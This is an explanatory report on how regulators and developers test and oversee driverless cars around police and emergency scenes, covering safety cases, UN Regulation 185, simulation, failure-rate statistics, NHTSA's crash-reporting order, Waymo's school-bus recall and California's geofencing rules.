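A safety case can also expose a dangerous assumption. Cruise's software let a car that had hit a person pull over if the software determined that the person was at the car's side. To argue that this was safe, Cruise would have had to show that the software could reliably locate a person after an impact. An assessor might then have asked what happened when the sensors could detect only one of the person's legs.

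UL 4600 requires the assessor to be independent of the developer's team, but it sets no driving test or maximum crash rate. The result depends on the quality of the evidence and on how thoroughly the assessor looks for gaps, since even a long safety case can omit a situation that later causes a crash.

### The UN regulation

UN Regulation No. 185 would require a safety case for legal approval in countries that apply it. The UN's vehicle standards forum adopted the text on 24 June 2026, according to Connected Automated Driving's *UNECE adopts first-ever global rules allowing fully autonomous vehicles* (2026). UN News' *New global rules clear the road for driverless vehicles* (2026) calls the package the first global regulations for fully autonomous driving systems.

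The regulation is not yet in force. The United Nations notified member countries of the draft on 30 July 2026, giving them six months to object (United Nations, 2026). Unless more than one-fifth object, it will take effect at the end of January 2027. Countries can still decline to apply it.

The forum adopted a parallel text, Global Technical Regulation No. 26, under a separate agreement that includes the United States. It would become US law only if NHTSA wrote its own rule, and US manufacturers would still certify their own vehicles.

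The UN rules require evidence from simulation, test tracks and real roads, plus a safety case and a company system for managing safety, according to *ADS* (2026) from GlobalAutoRegs, a website that tracks vehicle rules. An approval authority reviews this evidence before the vehicle goes on sale. The drafts of the rules rely more on these documents and on later monitoring than on strict pass/fail tests, according to a session report on the same site.

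This approach can cover police scenes that no fixed test includes, but its results will be harder to compare. One authority might ask for tests with officers' hand signals, while another might accept a simulation of a parked police car. According to a British paper from September 2026, listed by GlobalAutoRegs, some of the regulation's requirements also have no matching instructions for assessing them. The group that drafted the rules has begun a second phase of work that may correct this.

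End-to-end systems are another problem for that second phase. Japan has proposed examining whether they need their own requirements, partly because the root cause of a crash is hard to find. A test may show that such a car drove past a roadblock, but not whether it recognised the police.

The FIA's *First UN Global Regulations on Automated Driving Systems Adopted* calls the regulations the start of an evolving framework rather than a "definitive validation" of the technology. The FIA, which represents motoring organisations around the world, seems right to be cautious, since approval will initially depend on evidence that manufacturers produce under new rules.

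### Simulating an emergency scene

Much of that evidence will come from simulation, because developers cannot close a freeway and assemble patrol cars for every software update. They can instead turn one recorded scene into many tests:

1. Extract the road layout and the movements of each vehicle and person from the recording.
2. Replace fixed details with ranges. For example, a patrol car that weaved at 1.5 metres per second might weave at anything from 0.5 to 2.
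3. Choose combinations of values and run the driving software on each one.
4. Examine the failures and test more closely around them.

A developer could turn one recorded traffic break into 2,400 simulated versions by combining five robotaxi speeds, four sideways speeds for the patrol car, five distances between them, one to three patrol cars, patrol car lights on or off, and four kinds of weather and lighting. The simulated patrol cars must also react to the robotaxi instead of repeating the recording.

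Some simulations give the planner a correct, ready-made list of objects. These run quickly and can show whether the planner would pass the patrol cars even when they are correctly identified, but they cannot reveal missed detections or misclassifications. To test perception, the simulator must generate camera images, lidar points and radar signals, and the driving software must detect the objects from that data.

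Emergency lights are particularly hard to simulate. A simulator that draws a red glow on the roof of an emergency vehicle but leaves out flare inside the camera lens would make the vehicle seem easier to detect than it is. Artificial lights were good enough to train better detectors in the *PaniCar* study, but a test needs more realistic ones that cause a failure whenever real lights would.

Tests with simulated people can be misleading because many simulators use standard figures that walk and stand normally. More detailed modelling is needed to represent a person trapped under a car, an officer's hurried hand signal or a reflective strip lit by headlights. If the simulator models these incorrectly, running more tests repeats the error.

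Developers can check a simulator by recreating a scene they have also filmed on a track. Suppose a detector gives a real dummy lying in the road a confidence score of 0.45 but gives the simulated dummy 0.85. If the detection threshold is 0.5, the detector misses the real dummy but passes the simulated test. The developer would have to correct the simulator before using its results as evidence for that situation.

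A new international standard, ISO/PAS 34506, sets out how to judge whether a simulator is trustworthy. The assessment covers the simulator's performance, how its makers developed it and how testers use it, according to Highways News' *First international standard for trusted simulation for automated vehicles published*. The standard can support an application under the UN regulation but does not replace the regulation's requirements. Wayve's head of autonomous-vehicle policy, who contributed to the standard, said he looked forward to it covering the latest simulation methods, so it may not yet suit every simulator developers use.

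### How many successful encounters are enough

A car that handles 10 police scenes correctly may still fail often. If its true failure rate is p, the chance that it gets through n independent encounters without a failure is (1 − p)ⁿ. To find the highest failure rate that is still reasonably consistent with a clean record, statisticians set this chance at 5 percent:

(1 − p)ⁿ = 0.05, which gives p ≈ 3/n when n is large

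This value is the 95 percent upper bound on the failure rate. The 3 comes from the natural logarithm of 0.05, which is about −3.

| Encounters without a failure | 95% upper bound on the failure rate |
|---|---|
| 10 | 26% |
| 30 | 9.5% |
| 300 | 1% |
| 3,000 | 0.1%, or 1 in 1,000 |
| 30,000 | 0.01%, or 1 in 10,000 |

To show that a car fails in fewer than 1 in 1,000 emergency encounters, a developer needs about 3,000 encounters without a failure. If the car fails once, the developer needs about 4,740 encounters in total, with no second failure. Even a car that fails in 1 of every 2,000 encounters, half the permitted rate, has only a 22 percent chance of completing 3,000 without a failure.

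Collecting these encounters on the road before release would be slow. If a test car met an emergency scene that required a response once every 200 hours, the fleet would have to drive 600,000 hours to collect 3,000 encounters. That would take 100 cars 600 days, with each car driving 10 hours a day. The developer would probably change the software many times in that period, and strictly speaking, the earlier results apply only to the software that produced them.

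A large fleet could reach 3,000 encounters much faster. Cruise claimed 168,000 "interactions" with emergency vehicles in seven months, or about 800 a day. At that rate it would have counted 3,000 in under four days, though many of them may have required no response.

The mix of encounters also matters. Suppose a car handles all 3,000 without a failure, but only 30 involve a police roadblock. Testers can then be 95 percent confident that its overall failure rate is below about 1 in 1,000, but only that its failure rate at roadblocks is below about 1 in 10.

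The 2,400 simulated versions of one traffic break are not independent encounters either, because they share a road layout, a simulator and the same basic police manoeuvre. One weakness could therefore cause failures in all of them or in none. They are useful for finding that weakness, but applying the 3/n rule to them would overstate the evidence from a test with no failures. A developer could apply the rule more fairly to scenes drawn at random from a large collection that represents what its cars will encounter.

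### US plans for performance standards

In a July letter, NHTSA called on developers to focus on how their cars behave around emergency crews. According to NHTSA's *Trump’s Transportation Department to AV Developers*, the agency had documented cars driving into active emergency scenes, blocking ambulances, and failing to recognise and respond to flashing lights, flares and traffic cones. NHTSA did not define a test or a minimum standard in the letter.

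On 30 July 2026, NHTSA announced a three-year, $5 million consortium called ASCEND to gather data for the first US performance standards for automated vehicles. Its partner is SAE Industry Technologies Consortia, part of the organisation that defines the levels of automation. NHTSA spells the name "A2SCEND" in its announcement, *Trump’s Transportation Department Cuts Red Tape to Safely Fast-Track Automated Vehicle Innovation*.

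The consortium's budget is about $1.7 million a year, so it will probably depend heavily on companies for data and test scenes. Hunton (2026), a law firm, describes the consortium as an opportunity for the industry to define standards for NHTSA instead of waiting for the agency to impose them. The companies know the most about how their cars fail, but they benefit from tests that their cars can pass.

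NHTSA has separately planned a rule on "behavioral competencies", the driving tasks an automated system must be able to perform. The Office of Management and Budget listed October 2026 as the due date for the first request for public comment. The rule would require tests that are objective, practicable and repeatable. Stillman's *US aims to set guardrails for autonomous vehicle behavior* reports that NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, aims to finish the rule before President Trump's term ends in January 2029. The consortium's three years run until about the middle of 2029, so the rule may have to rely on the consortium's early results.

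A bill from Representative Kevin Mullin of California would give NHTSA two years to set minimum performance standards for how automated vehicles support emergency crews, Fischer reports. The bill does not specify the test. NHTSA is also preparing voluntary guidance that may include chapters on emergency crews, work zones and competence testing, and the comment period runs until July 2027, according to GlobalAutoRegs. In June 2026 the agency withdrew an earlier proposal for a voluntary national evaluation programme, according to Mondaq's *NHTSA Proposes Updates To Federal Brake Standards For Autonomous Vehicles* (2026).

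### Training for the test

A competence test for emergency scenes might include a fire engine parked across a lane, an officer giving hand signals and patrol cars holding back traffic. If NHTSA published every detail, developers could train their software on exactly those scenes. A car might then stop for the test's patrol cars but still try to pass real ones with different markings. Kidd and Spivey raised a similar concern about braking tests that always use the same dummies.

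Human driving tests do not measure a person's skill in every situation either, as an industry group run by SAE Industry Technologies Consortia noted in a statement carried by AI Online. But examiners can assume that someone who passes will recognise a person lying in the road, even though the test did not include one, while software trained mainly on upright pedestrians may not.

Bryant Walker Smith, a law professor at the University of South Carolina, told a Senate committee that "we can't have static standards", according to Land Line's *Senate committee stresses need for autonomous framework* (2026). He argued that the required level of safety should keep rising throughout a vehicle's life. A fixed test gives manufacturers little reason to improve safety further once most cars can pass it.

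Secret test scenes would be harder to train for, but they could conflict with the legal requirement for objective standards. Morrison wants manufacturers to be able to know "with certainty" whether a vehicle complies. NHTSA could publish the range of possible scenes and choose the exact ones at random. FMVSS 127 already does this to a limited extent by requiring cars to pass at any speed within a published range.

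Suppose a car has learned to handle 12 published scenes perfectly but fails one in 10 of the other scenes the test could include. It will always pass a test made up of those 12. If the examiner instead draws 30 new scenes at random, the car has about a 4 percent chance of passing them all. A developer could still train on the whole range of possible scenes, but the car would then have to handle many kinds of emergency scene, which is closer to what the test is meant to measure.

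The examiner could also repeat a roadblock test with ordinary cars making the same movements as the patrol cars. If the robotaxi behaves the same way in both runs, it may be responding only to the gaps between vehicles. The log would show whether the software had recognised the police, so NHTSA would learn more by requiring companies to submit logs with their test results.

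## Checks on vehicles already on the road

On 8 July 2026, NHTSA's administrator, Jonathan Morrison, wrote to developers of driverless cars that the agency had found a "clear pattern" of their vehicles interfering with police and other emergency crews. No federal test covers such situations, so NHTSA depends on finding these patterns after incidents occur and making companies correct them.

In the letter, NHTSA (2026) rejected the idea that emergency scenes are "rare or extreme 'edge cases'". Morrison pointed out that human drivers who obstruct emergency crews face fines and even jail. He told developers to start work on the problem immediately, promised to meet them by the end of the month, and warned that NHTSA would use its enforcement powers if they left significant safety concerns unresolved. Claims Journal's *Companies Must Address Self-Driving Car Interference With Emergency Vehicles,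 NHTSA Says* (2026) reports that the agency named no companies or incidents, but mentions local reports from late May that a Waymo in Dallas partly blocked the route of fire engines heading to a burning apartment building.

Developers have tended to call such events unusual and say they learn from them. Waymo said this about one of its cars driving through an armed arrest in Los Angeles, and Cruise's chief executive reportedly called the dragging crash an "edge case". After Waymo's cars illegally passed stopped school buses, its chief safety officer, Mauricio Peña, similarly said the company was proud of its safety record and would keep making fixes as part of its "commitment to continuous improvement", according to KSAT's *Waymo recalls certain models after reports of vehicles not stopping for school* (2025).

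Events that are rare for one car can be routine across a fleet. NHTSA put Waymo's driving at about 2 million miles a week in 2025, according to NPR's *Waymo will recall software after its self-driving cars passed stopped school buses* (2025). Suppose a car meets an emergency scene once every 10,000 miles, and a robotaxi mishandles one scene in 50. Someone who drives 10,000 miles a year would meet one scene a year, but the fleet would meet 200 a week and mishandle four. A company that can expect four failures a week can prepare for them, which supports NHTSA's view. Learning from each event is still useful, but it can start only after the event happens and the company finds out about it.

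Neither NHTSA nor the developers appear to have published an account of the July meetings, so the solutions the companies offered are unknown. Land Line's *Feds pave the way for more driverless vehicles* reports that Morrison told Reuters the agency would use its enforcement powers if the problems continued.

### What companies must report

NHTSA's most systematic source of information about these vehicles is Standing General Order 2021-01, which requires 106 named companies to report certain crashes. Before the order, the agency learned of such crashes haphazardly, from news reports, police or the companies, according to NHTSA's *AV Framework Updates and Request for Comments on Interim Guidance* (2026).

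The order applies to crashes on public roads in which an automated driving system or a Level 2 system was on during the crash or in the 30 seconds before it. NHTSA's *Agency Information Collection Activities* (2026) sets out two deadlines.

| Deadline | Automated driving systems | Level 2 driver assistance |
|---|---|---|
| Five days after the company learns of the crash | A death, someone taken to hospital, an airbag deployment, a vehicle towed away, or a collision with a pedestrian, cyclist or other vulnerable road user | The same, except for a towed vehicle |
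| The 15th of the following month | Other property damage, if it probably exceeds $1,000, no other vehicle was involved, or the automated vehicle did the striking | No report |

Waymo told NHTSA about the Santa Monica collision on the day its car hit the girl and filed the required report five days later, according to the agency.

The order defines a crash as a physical impact that causes, or allegedly causes, damage, injury or death, so blocking an ambulance without any impact doesn't count as one. The next table applies that definition to six invented events.

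| Event | Must the company report it? |
|---|---|
| A robotaxi hits a cyclist | Yes, within five days |
| A robotaxi dents a parked police car | Yes, the following month |
| A fire engine swerves round a robotaxi and hits a parked car, causing $5,000 of damage | Yes, if the robotaxi allegedly contributed |
| A robotaxi blocks an ambulance for three minutes | No |
| A robotaxi tries to pass a police roadblock, and officers stop it | No |
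| A robotaxi passes a stopped school bus | No |

In the fourth case, the delay could worsen a patient's condition, and the company would still have nothing to report. The attempt to pass police on Interstate 280 also involved no reported impact.

NHTSA last amended the order in April 2025, when it dropped a one-day deadline for the most serious crashes, stopped requiring several companies to report the same crash, and added the $1,000 threshold. The agency estimates that companies now spend about 19,200 hours a year on these reports, down from 31,300.

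In 2026, NHTSA sought approval from the Office of Management and Budget to continue collecting the reports. The agency received 14 comments, many of which proposed changes, but decided in May to leave the order unchanged. It argued that requiring companies to report near-misses would increase their workload. It also declined to require fleet mileage, because the order is an early-warning system and not a way to compare companies. It rejected independent verification of the reports, which it said would delay them.

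The argument about workload is reasonable for near-misses in general, because they are hard to define and a robotaxi in a busy city may brake for pedestrians all day. But obstructing an emergency crew is a much narrower category, and companies already hear about many of these events because officers phone them. NHTSA could require a report whenever a crew calls about a car in its way or has to move the car itself.

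The order seems useful for crashes. Between mid-June and the end of 2025, NHTSA received reports of 517 alleged crashes involving automated driving systems and 787 involving Level 2 systems. NHTSA says its follow-up with companies contributed to seven investigations and seven recalls by July 2026. The agency has to rely on sources such as complaints and news reports for events without an impact. It plans to turn the order into a permanent regulation, which will give it another opportunity to include them.

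### How the school-bus fault arose

NHTSA learned of Waymo's school-bus problem from the news. In September 2025, the Atlanta station WXIA-TV broadcast a video of a Waymo driving round a stopped school bus. NHTSA opened an investigation, PE25013, on 17 October, and its *Waymo AV drives around a stopped school bus* (2025) cites media reports as the reason.

The car in the original report stopped beside the bus, then drove round its front and past the extended stop arm while students were getting off. The bus's flashing lights and stop sign should have kept the car still, but Waymo said they were not visible from the angle at which it approached, according to ConsumerAffairs' *How do self-driving cars behave around school buses?*.

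In December, Waymo gave a different explanation for a group of similar events. NHTSA's *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 25E084* (2025), which contains the company's account, describes this sequence:

1. The car stopped, or began to stop, for a school bus with its red lights flashing or its stop arm out.
2. The software predicted what the bus and other road users intended to do.
3. From that prediction, it calculated that the car might be in the way of the bus or another priority vehicle.
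4. The car drove on to clear the way, although the bus was still signalling traffic to stop.

Waymo had designed its cars not to hold up priority vehicles, including public buses and school buses. This existing feature began to cause this problem only after an August 2025 software release changed how the cars predicted other road users' behaviour.

By this account, the cars recognised that they should yield but then misread the scene. The two explanations are compatible, because they may concern different events. One repair might not be enough, because a car that cannot see the stop sign needs a different change from one that starts moving again too early.

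The recall report also says that after Waymo changed its prediction software, its cars began to make an error at school buses that the company had not seen before. A similar side effect could explain why emergency officials in Austin and San Francisco saw old problems return. Correcting the school bus error without causing another problem is difficult. If Waymo made its cars generally slower to move, they might handle school buses better but be worse at getting out of the way of ambulances.

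Waymo's first known event of this kind occurred on 22 September 2025, when a car slowed to 5 mph for a school bus and then continued before the bus had retracted its stop arm. Engineers found the cause in October while investigating a rise in such events. On 30 October, a company safety committee decided to release a correction outside the normal schedule, and Waymo installed it on all affected cars between 5 and 17 November. The new software no longer prioritizes moving out of another vehicle's way over staying stopped for a school bus.

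Waymo owned all 3,067 recalled vehicles and had already repaired them with a software update when it filed the recall on 10 December, so none had to go to a workshop. The company knew of 12 police citations linked to the fault and no collisions.

### Whether the repair worked

By late 2025, the Austin school district had documented 19 incidents involving Waymo cars since the start of the school year. In one, a Waymo passed a bus while a student who had just crossed in front of the car was still in the road. At least five came after Waymo had told the district about a software fix, according to BGR's *Waymo Issued A Huge Safety Recall On Its Self-Driving Cars*.

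The district asked Waymo not to operate between 5:20 and 9:30 a.m. or between 3 and 7 p.m., when students travel to and from school. Waymo refused because it believed its recent updates were sufficient, according to Axios' *Waymo agrees to software recall to fix illegal school bus passing* (2025). Peña told KSAT that the updates had made the cars better than human drivers around school buses. Waymo's safety board had reviewed how often human drivers pass school buses illegally, but the recall report includes no figures, so outsiders cannot check the comparison.

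On 3 December, NHTSA sent Waymo *Information Request ID PE25013-1* (2025), asking the company to document similar incidents and explain its response. The agency thought other incidents were likely because the fleet drove so many miles. The NTSB later began investigating an incident that occurred in Austin on 12 January 2026. It is also examining one from 14 January, which involved a bus on a route for students with special needs. Both happened about two months after Waymo finished installing the repair.

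On 6 November 2026, NHTSA opened a recall query, RQ26006, the same kind of inquiry that followed Tesla's Autopilot recall. NHTSA writes in its opening summary that most of the incidents identified in the earlier investigation happened after Waymo completed the repair on 17 November 2025. The query covers 2,895 vehicles, according to Reuters' *US opens probe into Waymo vehicles over school bus safety violations*. Waymo told Reuters that it had made significant improvements and had received no citations since March 2026.

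NHTSA's finding shows that the cars kept passing buses after the repair, but the repair may still have made this less frequent, because the periods before and after it differ in length. For example, if there were 40 incidents in the two months before the repair was complete and 60 in the nine school months after it, most would have come after the repair, but the monthly number would have fallen by two-thirds, from 20 to about seven. NHTSA's summary does not give the real numbers.

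The later incidents may also have another cause. Waymo corrected one software conflict, but a car could still pass a bus if it failed to detect the stop arm or could not see the lights. NHTSA therefore plans to identify the cause of the later incidents as well as evaluate the repair.

Waymo's record since March is also hard to interpret. A car receives a citation only if somebody records the violation and the authorities decide to act, and the period includes the summer holidays. The claim would be much more informative if Waymo also reported how many stopped buses its cars encountered. Waymo could probably calculate that number from its cars' recordings, but did not include it in its statement to Reuters.

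### Construction zones and the freeway suspension

Waymo issued a recall in June 2026 because its cars had driven into freeway construction zones. One explanation in the company's filing is that the software gave too much priority to avoiding other hazards. If so, the fault resembled the one involving school buses, because in both cases the software put a reasonable aim ahead of a rule that should have come first.

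After that summer's software update, three Waymo cars entered a closed construction zone near Burlingame. The incident contributed to California's freeway ban and the company's nationwide suspension in November. Waymo told FOX 10 Phoenix that the restriction was temporary and that it was still testing on freeways with trained specialists behind the wheel.

The Burlingame incidents make it harder to accept a company's own tests as proof that a repair works, although they could have had a new cause and so do not prove that the summer update failed. In the school-bus case, Waymo reported "successful validation" of the new software without describing the tests. NHTSA received the recall report 23 days after Waymo had finished installing the repair, so it could not have used that report to assess the software beforehand.

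A suspension prevents further incidents even when nobody knows their cause. Driverless cars kept off the freeway cannot enter a construction zone there, whether the fault lies in detection, interpretation or planning. But passengers lose the service, and some safety may be lost too if human drivers crash more often on the same trips. Test drivers can intervene, but only if they stay more attentive than the operator in Tempe did.

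### California's rules for emergency scenes

Since July 2026, California has had three ways to deal with driverless cars that break traffic laws or obstruct emergency crews.

The first check is a notice of noncompliance. When a car has no driver to ticket, a police officer can now give the company a notice of what the car did wrong. These notices could record events that never enter the federal crash data, such as an attempt to pass a roadblock. But an officer has to witness the event and find time to write the notice, which may be difficult during an emergency. Because a notice describes only the car's behaviour, it also cannot show whether the perception system or the planner caused the error.

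The second is a requirement to answer calls from first responders within 30 seconds. Officials had complained of long waits for Waymo's staff, and a faster answer should help when a robotaxi has stopped in the wrong place. But someone must still identify the car, check its cameras and give it a safe route out, so the road may stay blocked for some time after the call begins.

The Streetsblog USA opinion article *Robotaxis Need Clear Rules* (2026) argues that regulators should also know what remote staff may tell a car to do, how the company records their instructions and how quickly it can withdraw their authority. These details matter because a fast answer can do harm if the remote helper misunderstands the scene. For example, a helper who mistakes a closed street for an open one could send the car further into it.

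The third is an electronic order that keeps driverless cars out of an area, a method called geofencing. It works roughly as follows:

1. An emergency official marks an area on a digital map.
2. The order goes to the company, which sends it to its cars.
3. Each car compares its own position and route with the boundary.
4. Cars outside the area choose another route, and cars inside it leave.

To follow such an order, the car needs its own location and the boundary's, but it does not have to recognise a patrol car with its lights off, interpret an officer's gesture or work out which streets a piece of tape closes. Geofencing is therefore a good safeguard against misreading a scene, but it doesn't make the car any better at understanding the next one, for which there may be no order.

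The greatest weakness is the delay before an order takes effect. Suppose a crash blocks a street at 9:00, police arrive at 9:06, an official issues the order at 9:15, and the cars receive it and comply by 9:17. If a robotaxi reaches that street every four minutes, about four will arrive during those 17 minutes and have to rely on their own perception. The first will arrive before there are any police to recognise. In the Austin shooting, medical crews reached the scene within 57 seconds, probably too soon for anyone to have marked out an area.

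Geofencing also works poorly when the emergency vehicles are moving. A fire engine on its way to a call, or the patrol cars on Interstate 280, would need a boundary that moved with them. Cars already inside a new boundary still have to drive out past hoses, stretchers and officers. Sending the boundary to cars also depends on a data connection, which could fail in the kind of disaster that closes the most streets.

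Geofencing should work best for closures that last for hours or that officials know about in advance, such as a large fire or a parade. It could also keep cars out of planned roadworks, as long as someone enters the boundary correctly and moves it as the work progresses.

### Federal guidance and the bill in Congress

At the end of July 2026, the federal government had no binding requirements like California's for calls and electronic orders. NHTSA's planned guidance, its first major guidance for developers since 2017, will not create any because it is voluntary. Its public comment docket covers emergency crews, remote assistance, procedures after a crash and companies' safety management, according to Fischer. Comments are open until July 2027, so a final version is unlikely before the second half of that year.

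NHTSA has more control over vehicles that need an exemption from federal equipment standards. In July 2026 it granted Zoox, a robotaxi company, an exemption to put up to 2,500 vehicles a year into commercial service for two years. The exemption lets the agency set operating conditions and change them later as the technology develops or safety problems arise. NHTSA could, for example, limit where the cars drive if they repeatedly blocked ambulances. It does not have this power over robotaxis that meet the standards, because they don't need an exemption.

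Representative Kevin Mullin's bill, the AV Emergency Response Coordination Act, would create binding duties for the whole country, in addition to the minimum performance standards it asks NHTSA to set. Fischer lists its other main provisions:

- Within 90 days of the bill becoming law, companies would need an emergency hotline open at all hours, with calls answered within 30 seconds.
- Officials could issue an order to keep automated vehicles out of an area for up to 72 hours, and the vehicles would have to comply within two minutes.
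- Companies would give every emergency agency where they operate a guide to handling their vehicles, and update it within five days of any important change.

Under the bill, companies that broke these rules could face civil penalties. San Francisco's mayor, fire chief and police chief supported it. When Fischer described the bill on 31 July 2026, Mullin had introduced it but Congress had not passed it.

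The hotline and the electronic orders would have the same limits as California's. The performance standards would take the longest to put in place, but they could achieve more because they would apply in the first minutes of an emergency, when a car can rely only on its own perception.

A federal law might eventually replace California's rules. The Department of Transportation has asked Congress for a pilot programme that would override state laws on automated vehicles, to avoid what it calls a patchwork. A single set of rules would be easier for companies to follow and for emergency crews to learn. But if Congress overrode California's rules before NHTSA had finished its own, crews could lose protections.

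### Monitoring in Britain

The draft of the UN's Global Technical Regulation No. 26 included a requirement for monitoring after deployment, and the United States voted for the regulation alongside China, Japan and European countries, according to NHTSA. Britain's Automated Vehicles Act 2024 creates a broader duty. Under the Act, the government authorises self-driving vehicles, and a named company is responsible for how each one drives. The government must monitor how authorised vehicles perform against safety principles, which must be designed to make these vehicles at least as safe as careful and competent human drivers.

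Regulators will be able to fine a company, order it to correct a problem, or suspend its vehicles' authorisation. They will not have to wait for a crash, so they could act if a robotaxi repeatedly blocked ambulances, even if it never hit one. The Act is not yet fully in force, and it is not yet clear how regulators will obtain reports of such events.
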